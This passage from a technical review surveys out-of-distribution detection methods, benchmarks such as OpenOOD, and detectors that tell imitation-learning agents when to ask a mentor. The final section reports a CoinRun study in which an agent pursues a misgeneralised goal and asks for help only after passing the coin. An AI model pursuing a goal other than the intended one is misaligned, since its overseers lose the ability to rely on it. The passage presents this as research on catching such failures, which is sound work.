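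Neither distance works as well in thousands of dimensions as the two-dimensional example suggests. With 2,048 independent Gaussian features, each with variance 1, the distance between two random familiar inputs is about 64, with a standard deviation of about 1. Nearly all pairs are therefore between 61 and 67 apart, and an input's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its most distant one. Real features are correlated and vary mostly in fewer directions, which reduces the problem for nearest-neighbour scores. It helps the Mahalanobis distance less, because that distance rescales every direction to the same variance, including those in which the features barely change.

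The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar input therefore averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64 if the features are Gaussian. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones by four standard deviations in one direction and matches them in all the others, a detector using only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.995. But this difference adds just 16 to the average squared distance, a quarter of a standard deviation, so the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.57. As *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) puts it, a distance "dilutes evidence that a few directions hold".

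### Irrelevant features and missing ones

Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy detectors lose in this way. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1k against three foreign datasets, which were ImageNet-OOD, Textures (images of surfaces) and iNaturalist (nature photographs). For each network and dataset, they found the directions in which the familiar and foreign features together vary most, and kept the strongest 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. Using only these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

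A working detector cannot choose its directions this way, because it would need the foreign images. Directions chosen using one foreign dataset are also unreliable on others. With one of the networks, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Some detectors are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data. The relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, subtracts an input's distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Li and colleagues found that on ImageNet-OOD this hardly helped, and sometimes hurt, in vision transformers, the more accurate of the two network types they compared.

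Some error remains even with the best directions, because the features lack the necessary information. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on examples of both familiar and foreign features, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. They treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as irreducible error for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more images. They also call the oracle a proxy for the best possible performance. It is still a demanding comparison, since the oracle was trained on the same kind of foreign image it had to detect.

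The clearest case is a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. It could tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. For images of dogs, it produced features that overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

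*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) claims to prove a general version of this for networks whose training data all come from one domain, such as X-rays. When every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help the network diagnose disease. An optimal compressed representation therefore discards that information, and a detector that relies on the representation cannot tell that a photograph of something else is not an X-ray. Real training only approximates this optimum, so networks usually retain some information about the domain.

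When the features that distinguish two states are missing, an imitating policy takes the same action in both. This is harmless if the expert would have done so too. But suppose a policy learned to carry cups from demonstrations in which every cup was empty. Training did not require it to represent the level of liquid, so a full cup may produce almost the same features as an empty one. If so, the detector gives a low score, and the arm tilts the cup and spills the coffee. Local generalisation fails here, as it did with the X-ray spots.

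Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, but policies often predict continuous quantities. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on networks that predict numerical properties of materials. In three of its five tasks, even a probe trained on labelled familiar and foreign examples scored between 0.49 and 0.50, so the features held no usable signal. In the other two, the probe reached 0.60, about 0.08 above the average detector. The detectors tended to do better in settings where the network's prediction errors grew most. This is somewhat reassuring if predicting whether an agent's action will be wrong matters more than identifying where a state came from.

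One response is to take the features from an earlier layer, before the network has discarded as much information. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* recommends this for networks that locate objects in a scene, and uses the deepest layer before the parts built only for the known classes.

Another option is to use a larger network trained on more varied images. Li and colleagues found that this helps, but slowly. The largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had over 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six standard scores performed worse than the oracle at every network size, and much of the difference came from irrelevant features. Some of the apparent gains came from networks pretrained on data that included ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn.

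### Likelihood and reconstruction

A generative model is a network that learns the distribution of its training inputs without needing class labels, so its features aren't limited to those that tell classes apart. Some generative models can compute the density they assign to an input, and a detector can flag inputs with low density.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that using density to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail completely. The researchers trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, which contains images of dogs, ships, lorries and other things. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density, new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the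 gap is about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of generative model also gave house numbers the higher density, as did Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher density.

Glow works by transforming an image x into a code z = f(x) that should follow a simple Gaussian distribution. Its log density has two parts:

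log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |∂f/∂x|.

The second part accounts for how much f stretches volume near x. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the first part and much higher on the second, so the second part seemed to explain their higher density. But house numbers still had the higher density when Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow in which the second part is the same for every image.

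Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For example, under a Gaussian model with variance 1 in each dimension, data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest. Their log density is on average 0.375 per dimension higher than that of samples from the model itself, or 1,152 higher over 3,072 dimensions. In the paper's approximate formula for the constant-volume model, the sign of the difference in average log density between the two datasets depends only on their variances, whatever the model's parameters. This explains why longer training did not help and why averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

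The explanation also implies that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises an image's density, and tests confirmed this. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Fog reduces the contrast of camera images, so an agent that relied on such a model might become less likely to ask for help as visibility worsened.

Li and colleagues add that a better density model is not necessarily a better detector. Suppose familiar inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign ones from a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. The correct model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A wrong model with a mean far below 0 ranks larger inputs as more foreign, which gives 0.921, the best possible for these two distributions. They found the same pattern in the features of an ImageNet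 network, using the Mahalanobis distance, which corresponds to a Gaussian model of those features. As they gradually replaced the model's fitted covariance with one that ignores how the features vary, the model fitted the familiar data less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

One proposed fix is to test whether an input is typical, meaning that it lies where most of the probability is. But typicality depends on which property is checked. A point at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has high density, but its distance from the centre is extremely unusual. The average of its coordinates is ordinary, however, since that average is close to 0 for nearly every draw.

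A generative model can also score an input by how well it reconstructs it. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, can reconstruct an input from a noisy copy. A large error suggests that the input is unlike the training images. Li and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. It detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, because it often accurately restored surfaces it had never been trained on. The score measures how well the model can reconstruct an input, and a model that has learned how edges and patterns generally continue can reconstruct many images unlike those it was trained on.

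Reconstruction also works on features, without a generative model. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) projects an input's features onto the directions that the classifier's weights use, and scores how much the projection loses. Confidence scores ignore the part that is lost. The method needs only the network, so it is useful when privacy rules prevent access to the training data.

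When a detector reduces each input to one number, a foreign distribution can produce the same scores as the familiar one. Suppose the score is distance from a centre, and familiar states surround the centre on all sides. A foreign distribution could place all its states on one side, with the same distribution of distances. Every threshold would then flag the same share of foreign states as of familiar ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a general theorem to this effect and extends it by showing that several different foreign distributions can produce identical scores. It recommends computing several statistics instead, which rules out some of these distributions, but others remain as long as different inputs can share the same set of values.

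### Disagreement between models

A further approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. The networks have all learned to fit the training data, so they should agree there. Elsewhere nothing forces them to. If H stands for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

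H(average prediction) = average H(each prediction) + disagreement.

Suppose two networks choose between steering left and right. If both give each option a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. If one gives left 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the total is again 1 bit, but disagreement accounts for 0.53 bits of it. An ordinary confidence score would not distinguish the two cases. In principle, disagreement can distinguish an obstacle that the expert passed sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right from a situation that the demonstrations never covered. It may also remain useful despite the problem that Hein and colleagues identified, because networks that are all highly confident about a distant input can still favour different classes.

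Li and colleagues argue that disagreement, too, is the wrong quantity. It reflects uncertainty about the network's parameters, which shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data from the training distribution, disagreement would vanish even on foreign inputs. They fixed the features of an ImageNet network and modelled the uncertainty in a final layer that separated aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection performance got worse and approached that of an ordinary single network.

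The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but it is weaker evidence about ensembles of complete networks. Enough data will determine all of a single layer's few parameters, whereas a large network can fit the same data in many ways. Even unlimited data determine its outputs only for the kinds of input they cover, so two networks that agree on every demonstrated state can still disagree about a new one. The stopping algorithm of Goel and colleagues depends on those differences. The greater risk is that the networks share a bias. For example, the five Glow models had different starting points, but all gave house numbers the higher density.

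### Supplying examples of the unfamiliar

If the trouble is that a network learns only about familiar inputs, an obvious remedy is to show it some unfamiliar ones. Outlier exposure trains a classifier with a second set of inputs that belong to none of its classes, and penalises it for being confident about them. The quantity to minimise is

average over familiar inputs of ℓ(f(x), y) + α × average over outliers of ℓ(f(x′), u),

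where ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label, u gives all K classes equal probability and α sets the weight of the second part. As *AP-OOD* (2026) describes, the outliers are a stand-in for whatever the system will actually meet, and for text they may come from a large general collection of web pages.

Hein and colleagues trained networks on very simple outliers, smoothed random noise and training images with their pixels shuffled. For a CIFAR-10 network, this cut the FPR95 on house numbers from 78.3% to 14.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of different classes, the FPR95 barely changed, from 71.5% to 72.0%. The network also remained 98.5% confident about noise images slightly altered to raise its confidence. A second method, which trains on the alteration of each noise image that most raises the network's confidence, reduced that figure to 11.2%. The FPR95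 on CIFAR-100 was still 71.1%, so training on noise evidently does little to help a network tell unknown animals from known ones.

Li and colleagues found that training with real photographs as outliers improved detection on most of the foreign datasets they tried, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy on images with a covariate shift by more than 10%. An agent trained this way might notice strange objects more reliably but handle ordinary ones worse in new lighting, which would make it ask its mentor more often.

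Another approach gives the network an extra class for everything unfamiliar. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples for the extra class were cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did not put hamsters and mice there, because they are closer to porcupines.

Any improvement from outliers therefore depends on how well they match the unfamiliar inputs that come later. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) proposes separating the part of a reported gain that remains when the foreign dataset changes from the part that disappears. It also notes that the advantage of outlier exposure has faded as benchmarks have grown. For robots, one natural source of relevant outliers is the states that a half-trained policy reaches through its own mistakes, but collecting them carries the same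 danger as in DAgger.

Vision-language models allow a designer to describe the unfamiliar in words instead. Such a model has learned from captioned pictures to give an image and a matching text similar representations. The designer lists the names of the familiar classes and a further set of negative words, such as the names of other objects. If s(x, w) is the similarity between image x and word w, and τ is a constant, one common form of the familiarity score is

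Σ over familiar words of exp(s(x, w)/τ) / Σ over all words of exp(s(x, w)/τ).

An image that matches "dog" better than "cat", "aeroplane" or "truck" gets a low score, even if the designer's own training images included no dogs. This addresses the case where the Mahalanobis score failed, because the representation comes from training on a far wider range of subjects.

The weak point of this approach is its list of words. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared eight vision-language models and found that adding a negative vocabulary improved on the best purely logit-based score for six of them, by 1.4 to 8.7 percentage points. It identified the size and choice of that vocabulary as the crucial factor. A word list works well for objects that have names, but it is harder to write one for errors such as a grasp that is a centimetre too far to the left.

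### Improving the scores

Some researchers who still develop detectors accept at least part of the criticism. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) confirms on other data that detectors without foreign examples perform far below classifiers that have them. But it also shows that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. In one widely used benchmark, the supposedly foreign images included a class the network had trained on. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. This correction does not solve the problem of the network that confused cats with dogs.

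*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) challenges the claim that detectors measure only a classifier's uncertainty about the label. If that were true, they should be unable to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. The study combined 56 networks with 21 detectors, and some pairings did come close to chance on this test. Well-matched pairings did better, and detectors that make fuller use of the features separated unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones almost as well as from familiar images in general. Detectors therefore measure more than uncertainty about the label, at least when the network and the detector suit each other.

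Finding a suitable pair is difficult because no single score is best everywhere. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial rule, based on comparing networks of similar architecture and accuracy, some pretrained on a large general dataset and others trained only for the task. Distance scores tended to do best with the pretrained networks, while confidence scores were more competitive with the others. A demonstration learner built on a general pretrained vision network would therefore do better to start with distance scores, although the comparisons used image classifiers, not policies.

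Scores can also be combined. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, examined 28 scores and found that several contain information that others lack. They combined them by majority vote and by three statistical methods that model how the scores vary together, and report significant improvements over the best single scores. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability and saw gains for some networks on Textures, but no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. These results are compatible, because combining scores helps only when one detects inputs that another misses. It cannot help when familiar and foreign inputs have the same features, since any score computed from those features is the same for both.

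Combining scores may also make a detector harder to fool. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) adds two signals to the energy score: how easily the predicted label changes near a decision boundary, and how consistent the network's output remains when the image is transformed in simple ways. Across four large networks, the detector had the highest average AUROC among 15 competitors on inputs altered to change the classifier's decisions. The attacks did not adapt to the detector, so the result does not show how well it would perform against an attacker who knew how it worked.

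Seleznova and colleagues also change the goal. They accept that no detector is best against every possible foreign distribution, so they try to identify the support of the training distribution instead. Their detector uses gradients, which describe how a network's output responds to small changes in its parameters. It computes the average gradient for each class and finds the main directions in which these averages differ. To score a new input, it subtracts the overall mean gradient from the input's gradient and calculates the share of the result that lies along those directions. This share is usually large for familiar inputs. The detector had the best average AUROC across six benchmarks and ranked in the top three in nearly every setting.

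The change of goal also allows a detector of this type to certify, under certain conditions on the features, that an individual input lies outside the support. An input without a certificate may still lie outside the support. For an agent with a mentor, such certificates would prevent needless questions but would not limit the number of misses.

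## What the 2024 surveys and later benchmarks report

Researchers who propose a new detector often choose their own datasets and settings, which makes it hard to tell which detector is best or how good it is. Three surveys from 2024 organise the field, and a shared benchmark, OpenOOD, tests many detectors under the same conditions. Nearly all of this work uses photographs and tests whether a detector rejects a new class of object. A robot that has just tipped over a cup faces a different problem, so its designer cannot assume that the benchmark results will hold for it.

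### How the surveys sort the methods

Yang and colleagues first posted their survey in October 2021 and published it in a journal in 2024. They group detectors by whether the score comes from a classifier's output, a density, a distance or a reconstruction error. This grouping helps explain how a detector works but is less useful for choosing one, because detectors in the same group can have very different requirements. One may work on any trained network, while another requires retraining the network with a large set of outlier images.

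*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by what the user can do with the model. "Training-driven" methods change how the network learns, with or without examples of unfamiliar inputs. "Training-agnostic" methods work with a network that is already trained. Some keep the same scoring rule throughout, while others improve it using the inputs that arrive during operation. Methods that rely on large pretrained models form a separate group.

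These distinctions affect which detector suits a demonstration learner. A laboratory that downloads someone else's policy may only be able to add a training-agnostic detector. An agent with a mentor learns the right action for every state it asks about, and a detector that keeps improving during operation could use those answers. Of the seven surveys that Lu and colleagues compare, only their own discusses such methods separately.

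They also distinguish out-of-distribution detection from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong predictions on familiar inputs. An agent needs both, because a wrong action can do as much harm in a familiar state as in an unfamiliar one. But if a detector flags a familiar image that the network has misclassified, an out-of-distribution benchmark counts the flag as a false alarm.

In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) survey detectors built on vision-language models, mainly CLIP. They counted the papers on such detectors that leading conferences and journals had accepted by June 2024, and found 13 on out-of-distribution detection, six on detecting flaws in an object's appearance and none on open-set recognition, which they consider merged with out-of-distribution detection.

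CLIP's training data covers such a wide range of captioned images that comparing a new image with it is no longer informative. Researchers therefore count an image as out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. If the user names only "cup" and "saucer", a laptop is out-of-distribution, even if the training data included many laptops. But a tipped cup counts as in-distribution because it is still a cup, even if no demonstration contains one.

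Detecting flaws in manufactured parts is closer to the robot's problem. Miyai and colleagues explain that CLIP learned to identify objects, whereas a flaw concerns an object's state. Some flaws are also hard to put into words. One standard test includes upside-down metal nuts, which a detector can recognise only by comparing them with a nut lying the right way up. The WinCLIP+ method therefore stores a few normal images and compares each new image with the most similar one. A robot could use its demonstrations in the same way, which would amount to a nearest-neighbour score.

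### Problems the surveys call unsolved

In the journal version, Yang and colleagues list four challenges:

- Researchers should state which kind of shift they want to detect and build their tests accordingly.
- Detectors should depend less on outlier images during training, because such images can be hard to obtain.
- A network that has to both classify and detect may become worse at one as it gets better at the other.
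- Tests should use larger and more realistic datasets, because methods that work on the small CIFAR images may not work on ImageNet.

Perfect detection isn't on the survey's list, so citing the survey for the claim that it is an open problem adds an interpretation. The survey's closest statement is about theory. It cites Fang and colleagues as evidence that detection is possible under certain practical conditions, and calls for more research on how well detectors generalise. The impossibility proofs and measured error rates do give good grounds for the claim.

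Lu and colleagues discuss how to make artificial outliers when real ones are unavailable. One method replaces the familiar object in a photograph with something else that suits the scene, but they note that keeping the quality of such images high is still difficult.

Miyai and colleagues point out that no one had yet used CLIP to detect individual unfamiliar objects within a scene. They attribute this to the enormous range of things that might count as unfamiliar. The gap matters for robots because a kitchen may be familiar except for one object in the gripper's path.

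They also describe a newer task for large models that answer questions about images. The model must detect when a question has no valid answer, for instance because the right option is missing or the question does not fit the picture. Two leading open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, completely failed to withhold answers. GPT-4V did better but still fell short of the best possible score. Models have changed a lot since then, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones.

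The scoring method is still useful. Each unsolvable question has a solvable counterpart, and the model succeeds only if it answers the solvable question and declines the unsolvable one. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero. An equivalent test for a robot would pair each familiar scene with an altered one and require the robot to act in the first and stop in the second.

### Single images and sequences

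Yang and colleagues restrict their survey to point anomalies, which are unusual on their own, and explicitly exclude contextual and collective anomalies. A contextual anomaly is ordinary in itself but unusual in its circumstances, and often occurs in time series. For example, a gripper closed 20 centimetres above the table is normal while the robot is carrying a cup, but indicates a problem if the robot is still reaching for it. A collective anomaly is a group of observations that is unusual only as a whole, such as a gripper opening and closing 50 times in a row.

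A detector that scores each camera image separately cannot reliably catch either kind. The designer can include recent history in the state, so that a closed gripper during the reach becomes a point anomaly. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length, so a fixed set of demonstrations covers a shrinking share of them.

Miyai and colleagues also leave out video because they see little connection between it and existing research on out-of-distribution detection. Lu and colleagues mention a detector's response time and the consequences of its errors as practical criteria, but only for anomaly detection. Both are important for an agent, since an alarm is useless if it comes after the cup has fallen.

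### How OpenOOD tests a detector

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents the second major version of OpenOOD, which supports 40 methods. Its four standard benchmarks take their familiar images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and a selection of 200 of those classes. Each benchmark also has a "near" group of foreign datasets, intended to be hard to tell apart from the familiar images, and an easier "far" group.

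For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues formed the near and far groups by image content. The near group contains photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. ImageNet's classes are so varied that the researchers could not easily divide the outside datasets by content, so they put the ones on which detectors performed worst in the near group. A large gap between near and far scores on ImageNet therefore partly results from the grouping and is not independent evidence that similar classes are harder to detect.

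Content does not always predict difficulty either. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.803 on the near group and 0.778 on the far group, so it was worse at rejecting digits and textures than photographs of unfamiliar objects.

Much of the work in building a benchmark is removing mislabelled cases. Tiny ImageNet contains images that belong to CIFAR-10 classes, and the OpenOOD researchers removed 1,203 of them. The ImageNet near group includes NINCO, which has 5,879 images that other researchers selected by hand after finding errors in earlier test sets. The other near dataset, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

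Such errors can hide real progress. Suppose 10% of the images in a supposedly foreign dataset actually show familiar classes. A detector that makes no mistakes would rank the other 90% correctly but do no better than chance on the mislabeled 10%, so its AUROC would be 0.95 instead of 1. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it would also accept 9.5% of the "foreign" ones, and each would count as a miss.

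In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the outlier classes used for training also appeared in the test. Detecting these classes was ordinary classification, because the network had already been trained on examples of them. Version 1.5 keeps the outlier classes used for training separate from those in the test.

Many detectors also have adjustable settings, and some earlier studies chose them using the test images themselves. Zhang and colleagues use separate foreign images instead. For ImageNet, these come from a dataset in the far group, so the chosen settings may suit far images better than near ones. Choosing settings is harder for a demonstration learner, which has no foreign states to use.

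### Scores and error rates

The table gives results for six methods that compute scores from an already trained network. ASH, the only one not yet described, simplifies the network's features before computing the score. Zhang and colleagues measured the AUROC values. The FPR95 values are estimates calculated from those AUROCs, assuming that the scores for familiar and foreign inputs both follow bell curves of equal width.

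| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 near | AUROC, CIFAR-10 far | AUROC, ImageNet near | AUROC, ImageNet far | Estimated FPR95, ImageNet near | Estimated FPR95, ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 | 74% | 57% |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 | 74% | 45% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 | 93% | 77% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 | 73% | 54% |
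| k-nearest-neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 | 80% | 43% |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 | 71% | 21% |

Real scores do not follow such neat curves, so the true miss rates may differ from these estimates by a fair amount. The estimates are at least of the right order of magnitude, since Li and colleagues measured an average miss rate of 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability, which falls between the two.

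Suppose an agent passes through 1,000 states, of which 20 are unfamiliar, and its detector has an FPR95 of 71%, as ASH does on near images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar states, the agent asks its mentor for help in about 49 familiar states and about six unfamiliar ones. It acts without help in the other 14 unfamiliar states, although the mentor is there to help with such states. Nearly nine in ten of its 55 questions are needless.

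The designer could lower the threshold until the detector catches 19 of the 20 unfamiliar states. Under the same assumption about the curves, the agent would then also ask about 71% of the familiar states, or nearly 700 questions. If the unfamiliar states were as easy to recognise as ImageNet's far images, catching 19 of them would still lead to about 210 needless questions.

Published FPR95 figures need careful reading because the name can refer to either kind of error. The estimates above measure missed foreign inputs. Zhang and colleagues treat out-of-distribution inputs as the positive class, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of foreign ones. Yang and colleagues treated familiar inputs as positive in their 2022 revision, but out-of-distribution inputs as positive in the journal version. The two figures are equal when the curves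 have the same width, but can differ greatly otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues define a foreign distribution as one that puts almost all its probability where the familiar distribution has almost none. If the test sets fit this definition, a perfect detector is possible in principle, and these errors come from the features, the scores or both, not from unavoidable overlap between the distributions.

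### Unstable rankings

Zhang and colleagues found no single method that was consistently best. Among methods applied to an already trained network, the k-nearest-neighbour score ranked first of 20 on CIFAR-10's near group but fifteenth of 19 on ImageNet's, while ASH rose from sixteenth to first. A designer who chose the top detector on CIFAR-10 would have picked one of the weaker ones for ImageNet.

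Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The top four methods on ImageNet's near group had AUROCs between 0.770 and 0.782. Zhang and colleagues trained most networks three times but used only one trained network per method on ImageNet, so their results don't show how much another training run would change the order. Some methods' scores varied greatly between repeated runs. OpenGAN, which trains an extra network to recognise foreign inputs, averaged 0.546 on CIFAR-10's far group with a standard deviation of 0.155.

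Advice about training with extra outlier images also changed between versions of the benchmark. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, which used the first version, these images hardly seemed worth collecting because UDG, the best method that used them, had an advantage only on CIFAR-10's near group. In version 1.5, outlier exposure scored 0.948 on that group and 0.883 on CIFAR-100's near group, about 0.05 and 0.10 higher than UDG. Maximum softmax probability without outlier images scored 0.880 and 0.803 on the same groups.

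This gain may depend on how closely the outliers resemble the test images. For both CIFAR collections, the training outliers and part of the near group came from ImageNet, although their classes differed. On the far group of the 200-class ImageNet benchmark, outlier exposure scored slightly lower than the maximum softmax probability (0.890 against 0.901). It had little effect on classification accuracy there, whereas UDG reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 68.1%. If adding a detector for unfamiliar states caused a similar loss in a robot, its policy would be less reliable in familiar states.

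Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its training images, needs no outliers. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the augmentation method PixMix gave the best result on CIFAR-10's near group, at 0.931. On ImageNet, PixMix raised ASH's near score only from 0.782 to 0.789 and lowered its far score from 0.957 to 0.922. AugMix did better, raising the near score to 0.822 and leaving the far score almost unchanged, though the corresponding estimate of the FPR95 is still 63%.

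### Changes in appearance and hostile inputs

The standard benchmarks test only for new classes. OpenOOD also has two "full-spectrum" benchmarks, which add images of familiar classes with a changed appearance and count flagging them as an error. The added images include photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, pictures in unusual styles, and a newly collected version of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues report that this setting is a significant challenge for all current methods. Yang and colleagues give a likely reason, citing earlier experiments in which most detectors responded more strongly to changes in appearance than to new classes.

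This sensitivity may help or harm a demonstration learner. Imagine a test with equal numbers of clear familiar scenes, blurred familiar scenes and scenes with new objects, and a detector that flags everything except the clear familiar scenes. The detector would get a perfect score if the test left out the blurred scenes, but it would have a false alarm rate of 50% under the full-spectrum rules. The robot's mentor would want those alarms if the policy fails on blurred images, but they would waste the mentor's time if the policy copes with blur. A benchmark cannot show which is the case without running the policy.

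None of the OpenOOD test sets contains inputs chosen to fool the detector. Yang and colleagues classify such inputs as a form of covariate shift and want researchers to specify whether their detectors are meant to handle them. A good average score is little evidence that a detector can. For example, the network that Hein and colleagues trained on simple noise became much better at rejecting house numbers but remained highly confident about noise they had altered to fool it.

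### Progress on near images

From the maximum softmax probability (2017) to ASH (2023), AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.957 on ImageNet's far group, but only from 0.760 to 0.782 on the near group. Zhang and colleagues found that, across methods on ImageNet, near scores improved more slowly than far ones.

Miyai and colleagues report scores of around 99% with vision-language models on common tests in which all the familiar images belong to a single class, and suggest that this is one reason researchers have lost interest in those tests. They also warn that the usual ImageNet tests may be too easy for these models, because the foreign datasets have little in common with ImageNet's classes. Newer tests divide ImageNet itself into familiar and foreign classes.

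In work from 2025 and 2026, larger pretrained networks and lists of negative words have both helped narrow the gap on near images, but even the largest network Li and colleagues tested could not fully separate ImageNet-OOD from familiar images. A robot's own mistakes may be even harder to detect, because a bad grasp involves the same objects as a good one.

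## Detecting unfamiliar states while an agent acts

Unlike the photographs in an image benchmark, an agent's states depend on its earlier actions, so it can drift into unfamiliar ones by itself. Asking an expert for help also changes which states come next. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) count the expert's presence as a separate source of distribution shift, because the agent never shared control during training. They write that earlier researchers studying detection in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward), including Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that shifts come only from the environment's dynamics or from noise.

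Successive states are also correlated, so a false alarm rate measured on single images is a poor guide to how often an agent will interrupt its mentor. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar states and a run consists of 100 familiar states. If the detector's errors were independent, 99.4% of runs would contain at least one false alarm. But the figure could be as low as 5% if the errors came in long stretches, for instance because a shadow lay across the table for a whole run.

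One remedy is to require several flags within a short window before raising an alarm. If errors are independent, a rule that requires five flags in ten states would raise a false alarm in only about one of every 16,000 windows of familiar states. However, the rule doesn't help with a shadow that persists, and it delays every alarm by several steps.

In many states, more than one action is right, so variation in a policy's actions doesn't necessarily mean the state is unfamiliar. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore measures uncertainty about actions by entropy instead of variance. Suppose half the demonstrations steer 30 degrees to the left of a post and half steer 30 degrees to the right. A policy that copies them accurately outputs those two angles equally often, with a variance of 900 and an entropy of 1 bit. A policy that hasn't learned how to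 steer there might output every whole-degree angle from one to the other equally often. Its variance is only 310, which makes it look more certain than the first policy, but its entropy is higher, at 5.9 bits.

A detector that separates good states from bad ones almost perfectly can still be useless if it reacts too late, for example after the agent has dropped and broken a cup rather than while its grip is loose.

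### Asking before or after the mistake

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent asks for help in time. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, not from demonstrations. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent jumped over it and kept running to the right. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

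A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, served as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that one step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at the same rate of help requests per step, so no method could do better merely by asking more often.

Five of the methods used signs that the agent was uncertain about its next action, such as a low probability for its preferred action or a high entropy over all actions. The researchers set the thresholds on the training levels, for example so that the agent would ask in the 20% of steps where it was least certain. On the new levels, it asked in almost exactly the same share of steps, so overall it was about as certain there as on the training levels.

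All five methods did better than never asking, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But most of the questions came too late. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be.

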